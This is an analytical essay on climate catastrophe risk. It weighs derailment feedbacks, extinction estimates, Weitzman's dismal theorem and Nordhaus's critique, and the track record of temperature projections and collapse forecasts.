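James Dyke and colleagues developed the idea in a 2026 paper that connects it to the Hothouse Earth hypothesis. *The worse climate change gets, the harder it becomes to stop it* (Dyke, 2026) explains in ordinary language that climate change could become harder to stop as it gets worse, and that in the extreme case warming would accelerate disastrously. Dyke sees early signs in countries caught in a debt "doom loop". Extreme weather damages their economies and makes it harder for them to repay loans. Borrowing then becomes harder, they spend less on protection,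 and the next disaster does more damage. In Spain, the far-right party Vox blamed environmental policies for the harm done by the 2024 Valencia floods and gained support afterwards.

Derailment is a feedback, and it would sustain itself only if its gain were at least 1. Five more years at today's emissions would add about 0.1 °C to peak warming, according to UNEP's 2026 summary, as reprinted by Desdemona Despair. To reach a gain of 1, each extra 0.1 °C would therefore have to delay emissions cuts by at least another five years. A one-year delay would give a gain of 0.2, which would make the original increase in warming 25% larger. Nobody has measured this delay, and it could be negative if disasters speed up climate action.

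There is little sign so far of strong derailment on a global scale. Total greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by 0.8% a year over the past decade, and they barely changed in 2025. Climate Action Tracker's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026. These improvements came while the climate was getting worse, but they do not show that disasters encourage climate action, because falling prices for solar, wind and batteries explain much of the change. Emissions also still rose in 124 countries over the past decade and fell in only 63.

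The examples also support a narrower claim than the acceleration Dyke describes. The debt loop mainly traps poor and vulnerable countries, whereas the G20 (the largest economies, excluding the African Union) produces 76% of emissions. A debt crisis in a small island state leaves its people badly exposed but has almost no effect on global temperature. The loop therefore increases the damage from each degree of warming much more clearly than it increases warming itself. The Spanish case does concern a rich emitter, but it involves one party in one country, and a rise in that party's support is not itself a rise in emissions.

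Derailment would be most dangerous after a large, sudden shock. Laybourn and colleagues use AMOC collapse as their example, because it would disrupt food production in many countries at once. Halstead gives model estimates of a 1 to 5% chance of this collapse at 4 °C of warming, but adds that they are probably too low. Such a shock could overwhelm governments, and past success in adapting to smaller, more local disasters is poor evidence of how well societies would handle it.

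### Extinction and collapse

Halstead's report is strongest on extinction. The most plausible route to extinction from heat alone is a runaway greenhouse, and Halstead concludes that people cannot trigger one by burning fossil fuels. Most modelling supports this, though there is some doubt about clouds. Halstead adds that the planet has been at least 17 °C hotter several times without all life dying out. Several attempts to model the direct risk of extinction put it at no more than about 1 in 100,000 over all time.

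To cause extinction, warming would have to kill even the people in the coolest regions and those with the most resources. Even 7 °C of warming would leave large areas at high latitudes where people could live. The exact figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on Halstead's models, but a very low direct risk seems well supported.

Indirect risks are much harder to estimate. Of these, Halstead is most concerned that failed harvests could lead to civil war, then to war between states, and finally to war between great powers with nuclear weapons. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or weak government, but they disagree about its future effect. Halstead sees little chance of climate change driving a war between the United States and either Russia or China, and a somewhat higher chance of it driving one between India and either Pakistan or China.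 Halstead's best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe by indirect routes, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is again about 1 in 100,000. Halstead struggles to get the estimate above 1 in 1,000, and warns that such models can give a false sense of precision.

None of these figures is an estimate of severe global loss. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could plausibly die if the break-up of stratocumulus clouds added 8 °C to an earlier 5 °C of warming, but considers the necessary CO2 concentration of 1,200 ppm very hard to reach. Halstead also describes the possible effects of an AMOC collapse on the monsoons as dire. The report therefore supports the claim that climate change is not a catastrophe only if "catastrophe" means extinction or permanent collapse.

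In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes, particularly the consequences of warming above 3 °C, and that societies might fail because famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease made each other worse. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not estimate how likely collapse is. Tandon describes a 2026 proposal in *Nature* by another group of scientists, who called for a global assessment of climate risk that would look for worst cases, because the IPCC concentrates on what scientists know with most confidence.

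Lower emissions scenarios make very high temperatures look less likely this century, which weakens part of Kemp's case. They do not affect the part about societies failing at 3 °C, which is close to the central projection for current policies. Dyke finds it hard to see how complex industrial civilisation could exist in a world that had warmed rapidly beyond 4 °C, while Halstead cites studies that estimate the damage from 4 °C at 5% of GDP. Dyke and Halstead could reach these different conclusions even if they agreed about the climate.

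For this reason, some people argue that uncertainty about damage matters more than uncertainty about warming. The next table tests this argument with invented chances of collapse. The chances of each level of warming roughly follow Hausfather's medium scenario.

| Warming in 2100 | Chance of this warming | Chance of collapse if societies are robust | Chance of collapse if societies are fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
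| Below 3 °C | 55% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 to 4 °C | 42% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Above 4 °C | 3% | 1% | 20% |
| Overall risk | | 0.08% | 3.3% |

The risk of collapse is about 40 times higher in the fragile world than in the robust one, even though both have the same forecast of warming. Moving 3 percentage points of probability up from the middle row doubles the chance of more than 4 °C, but it raises the risk of collapse much less, from 0.08% to 0.10% in the robust world and from 3.3% to 3.7% in the fragile one. In both worlds, more than half of the risk comes from warming of 3 to 4 °C, because that is much more likely than warming above 4 °C. Learning more about the upper tail of climate sensitivity would not settle this kind of disagreement.

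The argument is weaker for gradual economic losses. If damage grows with the square of warming, the damage at the top of the medium scenario's range (3.9 °C) is about three times the damage at the bottom (2.2 °C), whereas using the 25% estimate for 4 °C instead of the 5% estimate multiplies the damage by five. But if damage grows with the cube of warming, it is 5.6 times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom, and the two uncertainties matter about equally.

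Defenders of the economic models reply that if climate change only slightly reduces the supply of food, water and energy, it is hard to see what would set off wars and mass migration large enough to destroy civilisation. This is a good reason to doubt very high estimates of the risk, such as a one in three chance of collapse at 3 °C. But it does not justify very low estimates, because the models may show small losses partly by averaging over years and regions. A 5% loss is manageable if it is spread evenly over a century, but the same average could include a year in which drought hits several grain-growing regions together, prices soar and exporters keep their food at home. Economists would need to model that year, and how governments respond to it, before they could learn much about the risk of collapse from their results.

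## Whether uncertainty weakens or strengthens catastrophe forecasts

Nobody can give a precise probability for a climate catastrophe, because climate sensitivity, the damage per degree and the response of societies are all uncertain. Sceptics see this as a reason to dismiss forecasts of catastrophe, while advocates of precaution see it as a reason to worry more. The two sides often mean different claims by "forecast", and uncertainty weakens some of these claims and strengthens others.

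### The sceptical argument

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Forecasts of catastrophe depend on strong feedbacks.
2. Scientists know the strength of those feedbacks poorly.
3. A forecast is only as credible as the assumptions behind it.
4. Forecasts of catastrophe therefore lack credibility.

The premise that catastrophe requires strong feedbacks is true of only some catastrophes. Warming of 6 °C this century would require feedbacks far stronger than the best estimates. Current policies and average feedbacks would be enough to cause nearly 3 °C, so a forecast of severe global loss at 3 °C depends mainly on how much damage that warming would do. The premise that feedbacks are poorly understood is also only partly true. The effect of clouds is uncertain, but researchers know enough to consider an ECS below 2 °C unlikely.

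The argument's main weakness is that "catastrophe forecast" can mean three things: that catastrophe will happen, that it has some probability such as 5%, or that nobody can exclude it. Uncertainty greatly weakens the claim that catastrophe will happen, because every step from emissions to harm would have to turn out as expected. It makes an estimate of 5% less precise but not necessarily lower, since the true figure could be 15% as easily as 1%. It supports the claim that nobody can exclude catastrophe, because excluding something takes knowledge. But that claim is weak, because people cannot exclude many other kinds of disaster either and lack the resources to guard against all of them.

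A simple calculation shows how uncertainty can push probabilities in either direction. Suppose the ECS follows a bell curve centred on 3 °C.

| Standard deviation | Chance that ECS exceeds 2.5 °C | Chance that ECS exceeds 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 84% | 0.1% |
| 1 °C | 69% | 7% |

Doubling the uncertainty makes the expected outcome less likely and the extreme one about 50 times more likely. A sceptic can fairly cite uncertainty against someone who is sure that the ECS is above 2.5 °C, but greater uncertainty is more reason to worry that it might be above 4.5 °C.

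The appeal to uncertainty also undermines the S-curve argument, which holds that negative feedbacks will stop warming at a safe temperature. That is itself a forecast about feedbacks, so anyone who thinks scientists know too little about feedbacks to predict catastrophe should also think they know too little to predict safety.

Some sceptics argue instead that climate sensitivity is low. This position is consistent because it shifts the whole distribution down rather than widening it, but it requires evidence that the ECS is low, not just uncertainty about its value. In *What if climate skeptics are right about climate sensitivity?*, Majkut (2016) argues that a low sensitivity would make climate policy less urgent but wouldn't remove the case for it.

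### The precautionary argument

Advocates of precaution start from the same uncertainty:

1. Warming could turn out lower or higher than the best estimate.
2. Harm rises faster than temperature, so each degree does more damage than the one before.
3. An extra degree would therefore add more harm than one degree less would avoid.
4. Uncertainty about warming therefore raises the expected harm, which is the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probability.
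5. People should cut emissions more than they would if they were sure of the best estimate.

The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, describes uncertainty as a reason for a more demanding long-term policy. The blog Global Dashboard (2007) quotes the passage.

To test the argument, the table shows the expected harm from one doubling of CO2 under three invented distributions for the ECS, all with a mean of 3 °C. Harm is scaled so that exactly 3 °C of warming does 100 units.

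| Possible ECS values and their chances | Harm grows with the square of warming | Harm grows with the cube of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 2.5 °C (25%), 3 °C (50%), 3.5 °C (25%) | 101 | 104 |
| Wide: 1.5 °C (25%), 3 °C (50%), 4.5 °C (25%) | 113 | 138 |
| Lopsided: 2 °C (60%), 3.5 °C (30%), 7.5 °C (10%) | 130 | 222 |

Going from the narrow to the wide distribution raises the expected harm by 11% if harm grows with the square of warming and by 32% if it grows with the cube. In the lopsided case, the most likely ECS is only 2 °C, yet the expected harm under the cubic rule more than doubles. About 70% of that harm comes from the one-in-ten chance of 7.5 °C. (That chance is far higher than current evidence supports.)

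The argument holds only if the mean stays the same and harm keeps accelerating over the relevant range. A lower mean can easily outweigh a wider spread. If the ECS were exactly 2.16 °C, Lewis's central estimate, the cubic harm would be only 37. Damage to coral reefs does not keep accelerating, because a reef that has died at 1.5 °C of warming suffers no further damage at 3 °C. When losses level off like this, greater uncertainty can reduce the expected harm, because it adds a chance that the reef survives.

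Uncertainty adds to the benefit of cutting emissions, but it doesn't determine how much people should pay. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that people risk a costly and irreversible mistake whether they let CO2 build up and later find that the climate is very sensitive, or invest heavily in clean energy and later find that part of it was unnecessary. Waiting would let them learn more before they spend, but warming responds so slowly to emissions that they might learn too late.

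### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) took the precautionary argument to its extreme by showing that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe has no upper limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

1. Let C be what an average person consumes about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman gives it a value of C^(−η), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to 1% of today's level.
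2. Average this value over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The result shows how much people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future. If the logarithm of C follows a bell curve of known width, the average is finite, because the probability of terrible futures falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.
3. In reality, nobody knows the width of the curve. Researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which can never completely rule out a very wide one.
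4. Averaging over bell curves of every possible width produces a curve with a "fat tail". Far from the centre, its probability falls only as a power of the distance.
5. The value of an extra unit rises exponentially as the logarithm of C falls. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the average is infinite.

Suppose the probability falls as the tenth power of the distance of log C from zero. Each time log C drops by 1, consumption shrinks by a factor of 2.7 and an extra unit of it becomes 7.4 times as valuable. Between −1 and −2, the probability falls about a thousandfold, so the worse future counts for much less. Between −10 and −11, it falls only by a factor of 2.6, so the worse future counts for nearly three times as much as the better one. More data would raise the exponent and move this reversal to lower levels of consumption, but no finite amount of data would remove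 it.

At −10, consumption is less than a twenty-thousandth of today's, and everyone would have starved long before it fell that far. Weitzman knew that the infinity was not literal, and he removed it by setting a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He linked that minimum to the value a society places on avoiding its own end, much as economists infer the value of a life from what people pay to reduce their risk of death.

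The result is then finite but extremely sensitive to that value. In Weitzman's example, a society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life and values avoiding it at 1,000 times annual consumption. With η at 2, it should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. His formula gives the other figures in the table.

| Value of avoiding the end (multiples of annual consumption) | Share of consumption worth giving up |
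|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

A multiple of 100 is a rough estimate of the value people place on a single life, but nobody knows the right multiple for a civilisation. Weitzman concluded that economists cannot simply cut off the worst outcomes and assume the answer stays about the same.

He also argued that the worst outcomes were not especially unlikely. From 22 studies the IPCC cited in 2007, he put the chance of an ECS above 7 °C at 5% and above 10 °C at 1%. By one estimate, natural releases of greenhouse gases would add 0.067 to the gain, which would raise 7 °C to 11.5 °C and 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He rounded the results to a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

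Those figures are now out of date. The IPCC's current range leaves about a 5% chance that the ECS exceeds 5 °C. The same addition to the gain raises 5 °C to 6.9 °C, which would still be disastrous but is far below Weitzman's 11.5 °C.

### Nordhaus on the theorem's conditions

The Yale economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics of the dismal theorem but doubted that it applied to the climate. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he illustrates what the theorem requires with a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. As they include rarer and stronger earthquakes, the best distance usually soon stops changing much. Under the theorem it would keep growing, to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and beyond, so no best distance would exist.

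This can happen only if a fall to zero consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus finds that assumption unrealistic because it implies that the world should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a number with a million digits. Societies instead accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

The tail must also be fat enough for the degree of risk aversion. To check this, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of at least 15% over a decade were common, at 11% of cases, and falls of more than half made up 1.1%. The probability of a fall declined roughly as the fourth power of its size. Nordhaus calculated that even with a fatter tail, declining as the third power, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, higher than economists normally observe.

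Nordhaus's safety margin is smaller than that suggests. Weitzman averaged the value of an extra unit, and for that average a third power becomes dangerous at a risk aversion of 3. Economists often assume a risk aversion of 2 or 3, and Nordhaus's estimate of the power is only about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. The history of single countries may also be a poor guide to a global disaster, because a country in collapse can receive food, loans and refugees' remittances from elsewhere, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

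Nordhaus also found a mistake in Weitzman's temperature estimates. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of 22 studies, even though partly independent studies together give a more precise estimate than any one of them. Nordhaus instead used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive a ceiling for climate sensitivity of about 12 °C per doubling of CO2. The ice-core relationship should overstate sensitivity because warming also raised CO2. He argued that the theorem no longer holds if temperature has a ceiling.

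Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that a limit on temperature does not limit the loss because nobody knows what 12 °C of warming would do to a society. He was right that such a high limit offers little comfort, but by then the disagreement was about the damage from warming rather than the climate itself. Nordhaus's most useful objection may be that the theorem leaves out policy. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice of policy, however bad they are.

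Both economists ended up with moderate positions. Nordhaus called the theorem a useful reminder to look for dangerous tails. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind it than to its technical form. Those ideas apply even when expected harm is finite, because an analysis that leaves out a small chance of disaster will be wrong if that chance accounts for much of the expected harm.

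### Why extreme sensitivity takes centuries to appear

A very sensitive climate also warms slowly towards its final temperature. The longer warming continues, the more of the deep ocean has to warm, so the time a planet needs to adjust grows roughly with the square of its sensitivity. In an example from Roe and Bauman's *Climate sensitivity* (2012), if a planet with an ECS of 1.5 °C takes 50 years to complete 63% of its warming, one with an ECS of 15 °C takes 5,000 years.

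Researchers simulated an instant doubling of CO2 for a wide range of feedback gains. Even at the highest gain, 1.04, where warming would never stop, the simulated planet took about 250 years to warm by 6 °C because it could heat up only as fast as it gained energy. Over any finite period, warming therefore has an upper limit, so the distribution of possible temperatures has no fat tail in the strict mathematical sense.

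To see how much this matters for policy, Roe and Bauman used two damage curves from Weitzman's later work. The curves nearly agree at 3 °C but differ greatly at higher temperatures.

| Warming (°C) | Consumption lost, mild curve | Consumption lost, steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 3% |
| 6 | 8% | 50% |
| 12 | 26% | 99% |

People should be willing to give up less than 1% of their consumption to avoid the damage from a single doubling of CO2, whichever damage curve is right. But Roe and Bauman also tested a future with very high emissions, in which warming most likely reaches 4 °C by 2100 and could reach 8 °C. The mild curve then justifies giving up only 0.3% of consumption, while the steep one justifies about 40%. This difference comes from the damage curve, and the steep curve matters so much because emissions are high. The extreme tail of the ECS cannot explain the difference, because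 warming that extreme has no time to develop.

Economic growth matters just as much. Roe and Bauman assume growth of 2% a year, which would make people 141 times richer after 250 years. If climate damage then took 53% of their consumption, they would still be 66 times richer than people today. For this reason, the model gives a dollar lost in 250 years about a three-millionth of the weight of a dollar lost now. If growth stopped, that discount would disappear. The conclusion that people should pay little to avoid the risk of extreme warming therefore depends on two and a half centuries of assumed growth, as well as on the ocean's slow response, which is well-established physics.

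Roe and Bauman conclude that the most pressing questions are what effects 3 to 6 °C of warming would have and how well economic growth could cushion them. This undermines arguments for urgent action that rest on a tiny chance of 20 °C, but not those that rest on the damage from 4 °C.

### The record of temperature projections

Past forecasts of global temperature have mostly been accurate, although sceptics often say that earlier climate forecasts failed. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published since 1970 with the warming that followed, up to 2017. Ten were consistent with observations, four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

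A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to forcing or because the modellers assumed the wrong forcing, for example by overestimating future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. By that measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Nordhaus's 1977 projection was one of those that were consistent only by this measure.

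The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) points out that a projection combines a climate response with a forecast of forcing, and that the corrected comparison tests only the response. That comparison is the right way to judge knowledge of feedbacks, but predicting future temperature also requires getting emissions right. Some early models also succeeded partly by luck, because their errors offset each other. Several from the 1970s ignored the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them too sensitive, but also left out greenhouse gases other than CO2, which reduced their forcing.

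Results since 2017 are more mixed. On average, the newest generation of models simulates warming about 25% faster than that observed over the past 55 years, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. Some of these "hot" models have an ECS above 5 °C, and the IPCC adjusted its projections to avoid relying on them too heavily. Older models fit the warming since 1970 better, but the newest ones fit the past two decades better. *Comparing climate models with observations* concludes that it is probably too early to tell whether the recent acceleration will last.

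Warming has sped up. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* reports that human activity warmed the world by about 0.27 °C per decade between 2016 and 2025. The observed trend since 1979 is about 0.2 °C per decade. Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) puts 2025 at about 1.44 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, making it the second or third warmest year, after the record heat of 2024. In January 2026, the climate scientists' blog RealClimate added the 2025 data to its comparisons of models and observations, and found in *2025 Updates* that the overall results had changed little.

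Researchers still disagree about the hot models. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, describes a new way of grading models that favours the hot ones and implies 3.25 °C of warming under existing policies instead of 2.6 °C. Boardman and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier. Their TCR estimate barely changed when they added the record years, and giving the latest years more weight, by averaging over five years instead of eleven, made no significant difference. Their method uses warming since 1975, so it would be slow to detect a real change in the past decade. But a decade is so short that natural variation and cleaner air can mislead anyone who relies on it alone.

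The sceptical climate scientist Roy Spencer argues in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* (2026) that models greatly exaggerate the warming of the air high above the tropics. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the ECS is low. Less warming at that height would weaken both the water vapour and the lapse-rate feedbacks, and the two changes would partly cancel.

The record is good evidence for the models' transient climate response but, like recent warming in general, only a weak test of the upper tail of equilibrium climate sensitivity. It also provides no evidence about how much harm the warming will do.

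### Failed predictions of collapse

Predictions that society will collapse have a much worse record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The famines of that decade killed far fewer. The population grew rapidly, as Ehrlich had expected, but he underestimated how much more food farmers would produce.

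Hansen's forecasts were also much more successful when he projected a few tenths of a degree from well-tested physics than when he predicted a climate state nobody had observed. His middle projection from 1988 overestimated warming because it assumed too much forcing, but its temperature response to forcing matched observations. He later withdrew his 2009 warning of a runaway greenhouse effect.

These failures are a reason to distrust anyone who says collapse will happen by a certain date, but they are weak evidence against a small probability of collapse. If ten forecasters each correctly gave a different, unrelated disaster a 5% chance, there would still be a 60% chance that none of the disasters happened. People also tend to remember the most spectacular failures, and no one has checked collapse predictions as systematically as the 17 temperature projections.

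### Unknown unknowns

These estimates cover only the processes that researchers have thought of. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the combined uncertainty about emissions, climate sensitivity and extreme feedbacks means people can say very little about how much warming to expect. The only known ways for climate change to cause extinction directly were a runaway greenhouse and a moist greenhouse, but he thought there might be unknown ones, because people are changing the Earth at a scale and speed that may be unprecedented. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000.

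Ord's claim about warming is too strong for this century. Since he wrote, researchers have narrowed the range for the ECS, and the highest plausible emissions have fallen. Even an unidentified feedback can warm the planet only as fast as the planet gains energy, which scientists measure. It would also have operated in past climates. Geologists' estimates of warming during the PETM include the effects of every natural feedback active then, identified or not. That evidence allows for high warming, at 5 to 8 °C per doubling of CO2, but not unlimited warming.

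Forster and colleagues used similar reasoning in the IPCC's assessment of the ECS. They considered widening their final range to allow for unknown unknowns but decided against it because the separate kinds of evidence were unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. This decision applied only to the ECS, not to emissions, the carbon cycle or the ways societies might fail, and past climates provide no evidence about societies. Critics are therefore right to object when some writers cite the decision as a sign that the IPCC has accounted for unknown unknowns in climate change generally.

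A related dispute concerns very small probabilities. Halstead estimated the direct risk of extinction at no more than about 1 in 100,000. Some readers object that no argument about something as complicated as the climate can justify more than 99.9% confidence, so that nobody should go below 1 in 1,000. The objection depends on what happens if the argument is wrong:

overall risk = (chance the argument is right × risk if right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if wrong)

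Suppose Halstead's reasoning has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the risk of extinction would be 1% if it did. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000, some 50 times his estimate of 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. To keep the overall risk near his estimate, he would need to show that the risk would be below about 1 in 5,000 even if he were wrong about the climate.

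By the same formula, the overall risk can be below 0.1% even after allowing for model error. In this example it is 0.05%. Defenders of low estimates have a good reason to keep their estimates low even if the models fail, because a few thousand survivors in the coolest regions might be enough for humanity to recover. One participant who makes this argument puts the risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, well above Halstead's figure for direct risk.

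Halstead has answered a similar objection about economic damage by asking critics to name the missing effect that could make the estimates wrong by a factor of twenty. This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that direct damage at 3 °C will probably destroy civilisation, since such a large effect should be hard to overlook. It is weaker against the claim that unknown effects are possible, because nobody can name an unknown effect. Some of the largest omissions from the economic models, such as war, are already known, and researchers could study them now.
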